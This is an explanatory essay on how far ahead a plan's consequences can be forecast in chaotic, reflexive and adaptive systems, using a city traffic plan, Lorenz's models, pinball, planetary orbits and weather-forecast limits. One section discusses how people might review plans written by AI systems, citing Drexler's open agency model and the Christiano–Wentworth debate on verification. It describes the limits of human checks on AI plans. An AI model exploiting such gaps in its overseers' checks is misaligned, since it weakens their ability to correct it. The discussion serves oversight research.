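# How far ahead a plan's consequences can be checked in chaotic, reflexive and adaptive systems

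## What it means to check a plan's consequences

People who approve a plan want to know what it will lead to, but in some systems nobody can predict this in detail beyond a certain time. The atmosphere amplifies tiny disturbances, so a weather forecast for a particular afternoon has no value more than a few weeks ahead. Traders, drivers and voters respond to predictions, and their responses change what happens. Insects evolve resistance to insecticides. Better data and models extend the limit, sometimes by a lot, but do not remove it. Meteorologists, economists, control engineers and ecologists have each studied part of this problem. It also matters to AI safety researchers, who expect that people will have to judge plans written by AI systems.

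Suppose a city council asks an AI system for a ten-year traffic plan. The four-hundred-page plan includes new signal timings in the first year, two bus corridors by the third, a charge on cars entering the centre from the fourth and a wider bridge in the sixth. It forecasts that the average commute will be a fifth shorter by the end. The AI system is the planner. The council, with whatever staff and consultants it can afford, is the reviewer, which must judge the plan before anyone carries it out. A person, a committee or a machine could fill either role.

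The council can ask three quite different questions about the document in front of it:

- Is the plan internally sound? The costs should add up, the buses in chapter four should appear in the budget in chapter nine, and the bridge should not close in the months when the diverted buses need it. A patient auditor can settle all of this from the text.
- Will the next steps do what the plan claims? Engineers can run the new signal timings at a dozen junctions for a month and count the queues.
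- What does the plan lead to in the end? The council wants to know whether commutes will really be shorter in ten years, and what will have happened meanwhile to the shops in the centre, the bus company's finances and the suburbs beyond the ring road.

Neither an audit nor a trial shorter than ten years can answer the question about the plan's final outcome. Good answers to the other questions don't settle it either. The budget can balance and every measure can work as described in the month it starts, and the city can still end up with worse traffic than it had. Chaos, reaction and adaptation limit what anyone can know about a plan's outcome, though they hardly affect whether the document is consistent.

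### Horizon, baseline and skill

A forecast needs something to beat. The baseline forecast is a simple rule, such as the historical average: traffic on the bridge next March will equal the mean of the last five Marches. Forecast skill is how much more accurate a forecast is than that baseline, and a common way to write it is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline).

A forecast's skill score is 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it only matches the baseline, and negative if it does worse than the baseline. The predictability horizon is the lead time at which the forecast's error reaches the largest tolerable error, or at which the forecast stops beating the baseline.

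*The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) measured how far ahead weather forecasts remain more accurate than a baseline, the record of past weather. It examined a year of ensemble forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs its model many times from slightly different starting points to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes. Those probabilities remained more accurate than the baseline for 16 to 23 days when predicting the value at one place and moment, and for considerably longer when predicting averages over longer periods and larger areas.

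A single detailed forecast does badly near the limit of predictability, for a reason that applies to any confident long-range number. Suppose the temperature on a given date varies from year to year around its average with variance V. Someone who always forecasts the average has a mean squared error of V. A detailed forecast that has lost all connection with the real weather still varies around the same average, also with variance V. The two variances add, so its mean squared error is 2V and its skill relative to the average forecast is 1 − 2V/V, which is −1. Past its horizon, a detailed forecast is therefore worse than the average. A traffic plan that gives a separate figure for every street in year ten runs the same risk, unless its author has pulled the figures back towards what is normal.

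A horizon always belongs to a particular quantity and a particular tolerance. The temperature at noon on one day five weeks from now lies beyond the range that Buizza and Leutbecher found, so the record of past years is about as good a guide as any. Next July's average temperature is easier to predict, because hot and cold days partly cancel and slow influences, such as ocean surface temperatures that forecasting centres can partly predict months ahead, affect the whole month. Even a forecaster with no skill will get the July average roughly right, since one July differs from another much less than one July day differs from the next. The forecast can therefore meet the definition's requirement of tolerable error for years ahead without meeting its requirement of beating the baseline. Every forecast also involves a choice of scale. According to ECMWF slides on the same research, even a local,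 instantaneous forecast value is implicitly an average over some volume of space and some stretch of time.

Tolerance for error matters just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that the forecast of daily traffic on the bridge is typically off by 3% after one year, 8% after three and 20% after seven. Engineers who set the signals at the bridgehead may need 3%, so their horizon is a year. A council deciding whether to widen the bridge might accept 10%, which puts its horizon somewhere past three years, but construction doesn't start until year six. How far ahead a planner can see therefore depends on what is being forecast and how much error is acceptable. The council may get a usable forecast of whether bus ridership will grow over the decade, but not of the queue on a particular street on a particular Tuesday morning.

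### Chaotic, reflexive and adaptive systems

The weather is a familiar example of a chaotic system, one whose own rules make small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Two mornings that no instrument could tell apart can lead, some weeks later, to a storm in one case and a clear sky in the other. Forecasting the weather, however, does not change it.

A reflexive system is one whose participants react to forecasts, models or plans made about it, so a published forecast becomes one of the causes of what happens. For example, when a navigation app reports that a side street is clear, drivers turn into it and the street fills. People can also react to a plan before it is carried out. If the council announces a charge for the fourth year, some shops may sign leases outside the zone in the second year.

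An adaptive system is one whose members change their behaviour, or evolve, in response to an intervention. A tenant who sprays the same insecticide in the kitchen every month kills the susceptible cockroaches and leaves the resistant ones to breed, and eventually the spray stops working. The cockroaches don't know about any plan, unlike the shopkeepers, who moved because of an announcement. People often respond to both the plan and the intervention. For example, some buy a house in the suburbs because a plan promises a wider bridge, and some commuters adapt to the bridge by giving up the train once it opens.

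The distinction matters to a reviewer because the remedies differ. More accurate measurements of today's state extend the lead time of forecasts in a chaotic system. They help much less where people respond to the forecast itself, since the forecaster would have to allow for the effect of publishing it. In an adaptive system, the evidence goes out of date. Last year's trial of the insecticide measured its effect on a population that has since changed. A city has all of these problems at once, which is one reason to use it as the example.

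How long a forecast must hold also depends on the form of the plan. An open-loop plan is a list of actions fixed in advance, like the council's schedule of dates. A closed-loop plan is a rule that chooses each action from the latest observations, such as raising the charge by a set amount whenever the average speed on the ring road stays below a threshold for three months, and lowering it when the speed recovers. An open-loop plan depends on its forecast holding for the whole decade, while a closed-loop plan needs it to hold only until the next observation, so feedback can partly replace foresight. However, the reviewer then has to judge how a rule will behave in circumstances that nobody has listed. Feedback also helps little with an irreversible step, an action whose effects cannot be undone in the time available. The council can adjust a charge every quarter, but it cannot reverse the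 widening of a bridge.

### Why the question matters for AI

Reviewing plans is central to Eric Drexler's "open agency" model, a well-known proposal for using powerful AI safely. Drexler offered it as an alternative to the picture that had dominated discussion of AI risk, in which a single agent holds its own goals, makes its plans internally and possibly in secret, and carries them out itself, while people confront it from outside. His model assigns these roles to people and separate systems. People give goals as prompts to generative models, which produce many different proposals, most of which nobody uses. Other systems criticise and compare the proposals to help select one. Task-oriented agents then carry it out in small steps, within budgets and schedules, while independent monitoring guides revisions.

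In Drexler's scheme, plans are descriptions that other components and, with some caveats, people can read. The steps are incremental, so the scheme is closer to a closed loop than to an open one. It defines roles rather than the systems that fill them, and Drexler stresses that a critic may be as capable as the system whose plan it criticises. He writes of "human guidance" and of people directing the systems, which suggests that people keep the final choice, but he does not spell out how they would make it. A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model* reasonably objected that the short essay needed more technical grounding, and asked for a comparison with single agents in terms of control theory, game theory, mechanism design and other fields. In January 2026, Clark's newsletter reported that Drexler was still directing attention away from single systems and towards an ecology of systems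 steered by institutions.

People can steer such an arrangement only if judging a proposal is easier than writing one. Otherwise the council might as well write its own traffic plan. Some tasks clearly have this property. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, treats the asymmetry as a general principle that human supervisors can use. For example, people are poor at finding all the bugs in a large codebase, but they can confirm a suspected bug that a second AI system points out far more easily than they could have found it.

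Two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, have long disagreed about how far the principle extends. Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, describes Christiano as thinking that verifying solutions is generally easy in some sense, so people can delegate even the research on making AI safe. Some readers rejected this description. One wrote that Christiano does not think verification is generally easy and considers it hard to tell whether a job candidate is any good. Another pointed out that the claim is that checking something is easier than making it, which is compatible with checking being hard. On that reading, a buyer's failure to notice a flaw in a refrigerator is little evidence against the claim, unless building a better refrigerator would have been easier than noticing the flaw. Christiano did not reply under the post.

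Wentworth thinks checking fails all the time, and he argues from the objects in his house. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he would usually find it bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers do not notice. Buyers do not know what to pay attention to, and Wentworth expects people who delegate work to AI to have the same problem. In the discussion he added a case closer to the traffic plan. A hundred workers get one attempt to build a product that fails if any part fails, and it fails. Even afterwards, the worker who made one of the connectors cannot tell whether that part was to blame, because finding out would be a large and expensive project in itself.

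These examples count less against the comparative claim than against the strong one. But the comparative claim does not answer Wentworth's narrower argument that if people's survival depends on even one property of a system that they cannot check, it does not help them that everything else is easy to check. The two sides mainly disagree about how often that situation arises, and neither the refrigerator nor the Sudoku grid settles it.

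A programmer in the same discussion gave an example closer to the council's position. Reviewing a colleague's finished code takes much less time than writing it, but the reviewer often cannot judge whether the feature was the right one to build without knowing the plan for the whole project. A few months after release, people's use of the feature shows whether it succeeded, but it is still unclear whether the company is heading in the right direction. The reviewer's advantage shrinks as the question moves from whether the work is sound to what results it will eventually have.

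The usual examples of easy and hard checking are a poor guide to a plan's eventual results, because in both the thing being checked already exists. A Sudoku solution is already right or wrong, and an air conditioner in a shop already has its defect, so a buyer with enough time and expertise could find it. The traffic ten years after a city introduces a congestion charge does not exist yet. If a second AI system points to a suspected bug, the programmer can run the code, but if it warns that the charge will empty the city centre by year eight, the council has no comparable way to test the warning.

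Reviewers can also reject a plan they cannot check. No general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts, but programs that halt are easy to write, so a reviewer can send back any program that does not obviously halt and ask for a plainer one. Drexler recommends treating plans the same way, and calls poorly explained ones "good candidates for rejection". That is sound advice for a muddled budget or an unexplained construction schedule. It does not help with an outcome beyond the prediction horizon, which redrafting the plan cannot make predictable and which even a far more capable planner might be unable to foresee. A council that rejected every plan whose tenth year it could not foresee would have to reject all of them, including a plan to leave the streets as they are.

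## How small errors grow in chaotic systems

The clearest cases of outcomes that no planner could foresee involve no people. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found one by accident around 1960 while simulating the weather with a simplified model of twelve variables. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account. He wanted a closer look at part of an earlier run, so he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an old printout and restarted it. An hour later it had simulated about two months of weather, and the new numbers looked nothing like the old ones.

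Lorenz restarted his weather model from values on a printout, which were rounded to three decimal places, while the computer calculated with more. The two runs agreed at first, then differed in the last printed decimal place, then in the one before it. The difference doubled about every four days. At that rate, an error grows about a thousandfold in forty days, enough to move it from the third decimal place to the units digit.

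Lorenz left this story out of his famous paper. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, used a simpler model, three equations for a layer of fluid warmed from below:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X measures how strongly the fluid circulates, and its sign gives the direction. Y and Z describe temperature differences within the fluid. The equations contain no randomness, yet the circulation reverses at irregular intervals and never settles into a pattern.

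Lorenz also explained why a system that stays within bounds but never repeats must be sensitive to small errors. Such a system eventually comes very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow its earlier course, and the motion would repeat. Because the motion doesn't repeat, small differences must grow.

Lorenz also noticed that the height of each peak in Z almost exactly determines the height of the next, and he replaced that relation with a simpler rule. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 if it is below one half, and otherwise doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, repeating forever. Starting from 0.2001, it gives 0.9024 instead of 0.8 after ten steps, and 0.3904 instead of 0.8 after twelve. The gap doubles at every step until it is as large as the numbers themselves.

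### The Lyapunov exponent and the horizon formula

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which small differences grow. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ apart, their distance after a time t is roughly δ·e^(λt). Mathematicians define λ as the value that

(1/t) · ln(distance at time t ÷ starting distance)

approaches as the starting distance shrinks to zero and the time grows without limit. For Lorenz's doubling rule λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. For his twelve-variable model, a doubling every four days gives about 0.17 per day. The inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

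A system with several variables has several exponents, because errors in different directions grow or shrink at different rates, and the largest soon dominates. *Position* (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on forecasting with machine learning, defines a system as chaotic if at least one exponent is positive and its motion stays within bounds. The second condition excludes simple growth. Two savings accounts with different balances and the same interest rate also drift apart exponentially, but both are easy to forecast.

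The predictability horizon follows in two lines. Let δ be the starting error and Δ the largest error one can tolerate. The forecast fails at the time T when δ·e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ).

In a chaotic system, the forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so even large gains in accuracy extend it only a little. A tenfold gain adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times, however accurate the measurement already was. By contrast, a clock that loses a second a day is out by a minute after 60 days, and a clock ten times more accurate takes 600 days to be out by a minute. In Lorenz's twelve-variable model, each extra correct decimal place would have extended the forecast by about 13 days, as would accepting a tenfold larger error in the forecast.

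The formula is a rough guide, and *Predictability*, a technical review, calls it too naive for any realistic system. The exponent λ is an average, so errors may at times grow much faster or much slower than λ. It also describes infinitely small errors, but real errors are finite, and large ones often grow more slowly. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis* lets the growth rate depend on the error's size and adds up the time the error spends at each size, which generally gives a longer horizon than the formula.

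Suppose, using invented figures, that errors in some fluid double every hour while they are smaller than a kilometre and every day once they are larger. An error of one metre takes about ten hours to reach a kilometre and another ten days to reach a thousand kilometres. The simple formula, which applies the fast rate throughout, would give about twenty hours. But measuring a thousand times more finely would still add only about ten hours to the longer time.

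Constant disturbance further shortens the prediction horizon, even when the starting state is known exactly. Durstewitz and colleagues ran Lorenz's three equations several times from the same starting point with random noise added. With 1% noise the runs soon separated, and with 10% the researchers judged prediction beyond one Lyapunov time hopeless.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted in a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball keeps a constant speed and turns only when it hits a disk. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks.

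Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart strike the curved disk at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions, at least d/R apart in angle. Reflection doubles that difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After they travel the distance L to the next disk, the gap between them is at least (2L/R)·d. With Heninger's measurements, 2L/R is 5.

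The error grows at least fivefold per bounce. At that rate, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, an increase by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million. That is slightly more than a disk's radius, so if one ball hits a disk dead centre, the other can miss it completely. The horizon formula also gives about twelve bounces, with λ = ln 5 per bounce and the radius as the tolerated error.

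A good mechanical launcher might place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, which is precise enough to predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would extend the prediction to twelve. A further thousandfold improvement would add about four.

Heninger says that quantum mechanics rules out even those four, which is too pessimistic for something as heavy as a steel ball. The argument is that fixing the ball's position more tightly than an atom's width would make its velocity too uncertain, but a rough calculation for an 80-gram ball puts the limit from the uncertainty principle at a little over twenty bounces. The graininess and heat motion of the atoms in the ball and the disks are better reasons for stopping at an atom's width. The choice of limit hardly matters for the argument, though, because making the starting error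 more than a million times smaller extends the horizon only from a dozen bounces to a couple of dozen.

Heninger concludes that chaos limits the abilities of any intelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* called this a non sequitur, because the calculation is for an idealised table with no player and doesn't show how well the game could be played. Heninger's own description of professional pinball supports this objection. Good players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the part of the table where its motion is chaotic. The calculation therefore shows a limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the path of an untouched ball, but a player who can act again every few seconds doesn't need to forecast nearly that far.

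### The planets

A chaotic system can have a short or a long prediction horizon. The motion of the planets is chaotic, which Laskar discovered in 1989 by calculating the slow deformation of their orbits over 200 million years. He found a Lyapunov time of about five million years for the inner planets (Laskar 2012, *Is the Solar System Stable?*). An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years.

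Laskar's figures assume that errors grow tenfold every 10 million years, which corresponds to a Lyapunov time of about 4.3 million years rather than five. With exactly five, the error after 100 million years would be about twenty times smaller, but it would still reach 150 million kilometres after 115 million years instead of 100. The horizon is hard to extend but easy to estimate because it depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so even a large mistake about that error hardly changes it.

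A pinball's path becomes unpredictable within seconds, and the weather within a few weeks. Chaos in the planets' orbits has no noticeable effect over the ten years of a city's traffic plan. Lorenz could not tell from his equations how far ahead the weather could be predicted, and he wrote in 1963 that the limit for the real atmosphere might be a few days or a few centuries.

### What stays predictable

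A forecaster who has lost track of a chaotic system's exact state can still know the range of its values and how often they occur. In Lorenz's doubling rule, almost every starting number eventually produces values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Nobody can predict the thousandth value from a rounded start, but it has an even chance of being above one half and a one in ten chance of lying between 0.3 and 0.4, and the long-run average is one half. Lorenz also proved that every solution of his fluid equations ends up inside a bounded region and stays there. He remarked that the statistics of turbulent flow are often regular even though its details look haphazard.

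Conserved quantities also remain predictable. The ball on Heninger's frictionless table never changes speed, so we can predict how far it will have travelled after ten seconds, though not where it will be. A conserved quantity helps only if it limits the outcome we want to predict. The solar system conserves its total energy and angular momentum, but the outer planets are so massive that exchanging small amounts of either with them could in principle disrupt the inner planets' orbits.

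The inner planets have nevertheless stayed in order. Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023), in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, found that their orbits are statistically stable for about a thousand times longer than their Lyapunov time. They propose that the strongest of the gravitational resonances that cause the chaos share three symmetries, which only weaker resonances break. As a result, some combinations of the orbits' properties are nearly conserved, drifting over timescales of up to about 500 million years, and this constrains the orbits. The general shape of the orbits may therefore last for billions of years, even though the short Lyapunov time prevents anyone from predicting the planets' exact positions that far ahead.

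Simulations can also give the odds of an outcome. Laskar ran 1,000 versions of the solar system for five billion years from nearly identical starting points, and in about 1% of them Mercury's orbit became very elongated, which could lead to a collision with Venus. No single run forecasts Mercury's real path, but together the runs show what range of paths is possible and how common each kind is. Motter and Campbell explain why calculations with many rounding errors can be trusted for this purpose. A computed path drifts away from the true path with the same starting point, but for a long time it stays close to the true path from a slightly different starting point. Lorenz's rounded run, for example, was as typical of his model as the original.

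These odds depend on the equations used to compute them. Laskar repeated the experiment without general relativity, expecting a more stable system, but Mercury's orbit became extremely elongated in more than half of the 1,000 runs, compared with about one in a hundred when relativity was included. Relativity turns Mercury's orbit by an extra 0.43 arcseconds a year, about an eight-thousandth of a degree. This small effect keeps the orbit's rate of rotation further from that of Jupiter's orbit, and so away from a damaging resonance. A reviewer who receives probabilities from a chaotic model should therefore worry more about what the model leaves out than about the exact starting values.

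### When even the averages fail

Some systems can settle into more than one regime, each with its own averages. Motter and Campbell describe a strongly damped pendulum with a regular driving force, which ends up rotating either clockwise or anticlockwise in a perfectly regular motion. The boundary between the starting states that lead to each direction is infinitely intricate, and near it a tiny error in the starting state can permanently change which way the pendulum rotates. Averaging the two motions would wrongly suggest that the pendulum does not rotate.

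A system can also change regime. Durstewitz and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. A random disturbance can knock the system from one regime into another, or a slowly changing condition, such as the concentration of greenhouse gases, can make the current regime disappear. They consider coexisting regimes normal in large systems such as the brain and the climate. After a change of regime, past records are of little use for predicting what comes next. Some models that learn a system's underlying rules can anticipate such a change. One that Durstewitz's group trained on a simulated nerve cell predicted a switch to a firing pattern that was absent from its training data. But they say the general version of this problem is intractable.

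Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, also describe systems whose statistics change unpredictably over time. In these systems, as in those with several regimes, sampling typical futures is not a reliable way to estimate the odds. A few patterns may still hold, such as how energy divides between large and small eddies in a fluid, and Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

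### Systems that are undecidable from an exact start

In 1990 Cris Moore showed that a particle moving through a suitable three-dimensional landscape of forces can carry out the steps of any computer program (Quanta Magazine, 2025). No general method can decide whether any given program will halt, so none can tell, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever reach the region that represents halting. This holds even if the starting point is known exactly. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved the same for a single particle bouncing between fixed walls on a flat table, and they treat undecidability as an obstacle separate from sensitivity to small errors. Neither result reduces how far ahead an ordinary plan can be checked. A question about a plan's tenth year concerns a finite time, and given an exact start, one can follow the particle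 for any finite time by working out each bounce in turn. The billiard construction also requires walls with infinitely many ripples, and its computation depends on the particle's exact position, so errors the size of an atom would soon corrupt it.

### Systems whose equations nobody knows

Researchers know that the pinball table, Lorenz's fluid and the planets are chaotic because they can write down the equations for them. They can't do this for most of the systems that plans concern, and Heninger and Johnson accept that unpredictability is harder to prove for messier systems. Single nerve cells and small networks of them behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others, and it is still unclear whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale disturbances up to the scale of behaviour.

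Durstewitz and colleagues go further and write that most complex systems in nature and society are almost inevitably chaotic, because chaos arises naturally in networks of many varied and strongly nonlinear parts. This is a reason to expect chaos in an economy, but it is not a measurement of it. They also give the case against their own view, which is that most of the theory concerns fully observed systems with few variables, no noise and fixed rules, whereas real data usually come from large, noisy, changing systems that people observe only in part.

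Measuring λ from records alone is difficult. Nearby states drift apart in random systems as well as chaotic ones, so noise can be mistaken for chaos. The estimate also needs a long record of a system that isn't changing. Durstewitz and colleagues commonly simulate 1,000 steps or more, and often over 10,000, to estimate such long-run properties of a model. Seventy years of quarterly national accounts provide only 280 data points, from an economy that changed a great deal over that time. Ecologists have the same problem with short population records.

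A more modest approach is to test whether a series has structure that a linear model with random shocks could not produce. The analyst scrambles the data in a way that preserves its linear correlations, repeats this many times and checks whether the real series differs clearly from the scrambled copies. Economists have applied tests for nonlinearity and chaos to share prices, exchange rates and monetary statistics since the 1980s. They have often found nonlinear structure, such as the tendency of turbulent days on the stock market to cluster, but no generally accepted evidence of chaos. The records are short and noisy, so these results don't rule chaos out.

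Ruling out chaos would not make the economy predictable, because outside shocks and people's reactions limit forecasts even without chaos. But it would change how much forecasts could gain from better information. If an adviser tells the city council that traffic is chaotic and that better traffic counts would therefore barely improve the forecast, the council should ask how fast errors grow and what data the adviser used to estimate that rate.

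## How far ahead the weather can be forecast

Weather forecasters have better measurements of how far ahead they can predict than anyone else, because they predict the whole globe every day and can check each prediction within a fortnight. Their usual score, the anomaly correlation, measures how closely the forecast departures from normal weather for the date match the actual ones. They most often compute it for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about five and a half kilometres up. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters treat 0.6 as the end of useful skill. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts the useful range of the best single forecasts, from ECMWF, at about 10 days by this measure, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. Hurricane forecasts improved even faster. The US National Hurricane Center's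 average error for an Atlantic storm's position was smaller five days ahead in 2016 than two days ahead in 1990.

These gains came from better observations, better models and faster computers. The horizon formula implies that better starting data would keep adding days to forecasts, but Lorenz came to think that the atmosphere has a stricter limit.

### Why the limit may be finite

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids obey exact laws but that no observer could distinguish them from systems that contain randomness. Air moves in eddies of every size, from gusts at a street corner to storm systems thousands of kilometres across, and small eddies turn over much faster than large ones. An error about a small eddy spoils the forecast of that eddy within roughly one turnover. The error then affects the forecast of slightly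 larger eddies, and so spreads from size to size. A more accurate observing network extends the forecast only a little, because it confines the initial error to smaller eddies, where errors spread fastest.

A short sum shows why this can produce a fixed limit. ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) sets it out in terms of the energy spectrum E(k), which describes how the air's kinetic energy divides among eddies of different sizes. The wavenumber k is the inverse of an eddy's size. An error takes about

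t(k) = k^(−3/2) · E(k)^(−1/2)

to spread to eddies twice as large. For eddies smaller than about 400 km, E(k) falls roughly as k^(−5/3). Substituting this gives a delay proportional to k^(−2/3), or to the eddy's size raised to the power 2/3. Each halving of the size therefore multiplies the delay by 2^(−2/3), about 0.63. If the last and slowest step takes a time τ, the whole climb takes

T = τ · (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = τ ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ,

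however small the eddies in which the error began.

Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes five days to spread through the last step, from eddies of 2,500 km to eddies of 5,000 km. An error that begins in eddies of about 150 km then reaches the largest scale after 12.2 days. An error that begins at 5 km takes 13.4 days, and one that begins at 5 metres takes 13.5. If the starting data had no errors at scales larger than 5 metres, removing smaller and smaller ones as well would add about two minutes in total.

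The result depends on the spectrum. If E(k) falls as k^(−p), each halving of eddy size multiplies the delay by 2^(−(3−p)/2), which is less than 1 only when p is less than 3. At p = 3 every halving adds the same delay, so finer observations extend the forecast without limit, and with a steeper spectrum each halving adds more than the one before. In the real atmosphere, p is close to 3 for eddies larger than about 400 km and close to 5/3 for smaller ones. In the same rough sum, an error takes four equal delays to grow from 400 to 6,400 km, and all the scales below 400 km together add 1.7 more of these delays. The total is still finite, but most of it comes from the large eddies.

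Meteorologists accept this theory more readily than the model Lorenz used to reach it. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008), the main objection is that he combined the equations for two-dimensional flow with a 5/3 spectrum. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count that study among several that confirmed his conclusion. In *The real butterfly effect* (2014), Palmer, Döring and Seregin identify a deeper gap: nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have such a limit. Viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, so eddies cannot keep getting smaller indefinitely. From simulations and operational forecasts, they conclude that the limit is real for errors that are small compared with the weather but large compared with the smallest eddies. They also describe the effect as intermittent and say that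 an ensemble can warn forecasters when it is about to matter.

### From two weeks to three

The two-week estimate is older than Lorenz's argument. Charney and colleagues made it in 1966 using an early global model in which errors doubled every five days, and so grew only about sevenfold in two weeks. The estimate is still used, although errors of ordinary size double in about a day in current models. Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Predictability and Prediction*, compare the two-week limit to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady pace. They consider the limit a reasonable extrapolation from the models of the 1960s, not fundamental physics.

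Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with a much better model. They ran ECMWF's 9-kilometre forecasting system for 20 days from six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they made ten runs whose starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty in real measurements, and ten more whose differences were a tenth as large. The first set of runs became as different from one another as randomly chosen weather after 10 to 12 days, and the second set after 14 to 15 days. One run, started on 24 December from a nearly perfect initial state, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe 15 days later and extreme cold across most of the United States. Northern Europe in fact had a severe cold spell, and temperatures across most of the United States stayed close to normal.

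They fitted the growth of the error ε, measured as a fraction of its maximum, with the equation

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε).

The term αε is ordinary exponential growth. The term β stands for errors that rise from thunderstorms and other small-scale processes however good the starting data are. While the error is well below its maximum, it takes a time

T = (1/α) · ln[(αΔ + β) ÷ (αδ + β)]

to grow from δ to Δ. With β = 0 this is the usual horizon formula, which has no upper bound. With β above zero, T approaches a finite value as δ shrinks to nothing. Zhang and colleagues tried a starting error of one ten-billionth of the maximum, and the fitted curve hardly moved from the one for their smaller errors. Beyond a tenfold improvement, they concluded, better data might add only hours or minutes.

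That tenfold improvement would still add three to five days. Halving today's starting errors would add about two days, and cutting them by 20% would add about one. The limit was much shorter for small weather systems, at under 3 days for features smaller than 200 km, under 5 days below 400 km and under 10 days below 1,000 km. A forecaster could therefore in principle see a storm system coming a week or more ahead, but not the thunderstorms inside it.

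These figures assume a perfect model and come from two short periods. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method and the experiments in a comment, and Zhang's group defended them in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) compared two almost identical global simulations, fine enough to represent thunderstorms directly, and called the result an upper bound on predictability because real forecasts also have model errors. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that errors in experiments of this kind, by Judt and others, level off after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

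All of these limits apply to a single forecast of the weather at a given moment. Buizza and Leutbecher's finding of 16 to 23 days for ECMWF's ensemble is consistent with them, because forecast probabilities stay useful for longer than a single forecast does. Some patterns can also be predicted further ahead than others. Shen and colleagues cite a predictability limit of 22 days for Indian monsoon rainfall in a model that couples the atmosphere to the ocean.

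### Machine-learning forecasts

Neural networks now forecast the weather up to two weeks ahead as well as the best physics-based models, and by many measures better, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Most of them learn from about forty years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a model. Given the state of the atmosphere, the network predicts the state some hours later, then runs again on its own output. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that Pangu-Weather, one of the best-known networks, keeps its anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 9.3 days when it moves forward a day at a time. For a network they trained themselves, the figure was 9.1 days. The test periods differ from those behind ECMWF's 10 days, so the systems can't be ranked by these figures, but the horizon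 of a single forecast remains nine or ten days. The networks also have known weaknesses, including difficulty forecasting extremes more severe than any in their training data.

Vonich and Hakim tested whether a better starting state would have given a much longer forecast. They used GraphCast, a network that predicts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps, with a one-degree grid (about 110 km at the equator). They ran it for two days from the ERA5 record and compared each step with the weather that followed. They then calculated how a small change in each starting value would alter the total error, and adjusted all the values to reduce it. After many rounds of adjustment, they lengthened the forecast by three days and adjusted again, repeating this until it covered 14 days. They did this for 732 starting times, noon and midnight on every day of 2020.

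The tuned forecasts had on average 86% less squared error at ten days than forecasts from the unadjusted ERA5 data, so a typical error was a little over a third as large. The reduction was never below 77%. For 61 of the starting dates, the researchers repeated the tuning over 32 days with more precise arithmetic. Those forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary ones on day 5. They kept useful skill for 27.5 days and stayed measurably better than the untuned forecasts for 33 days.

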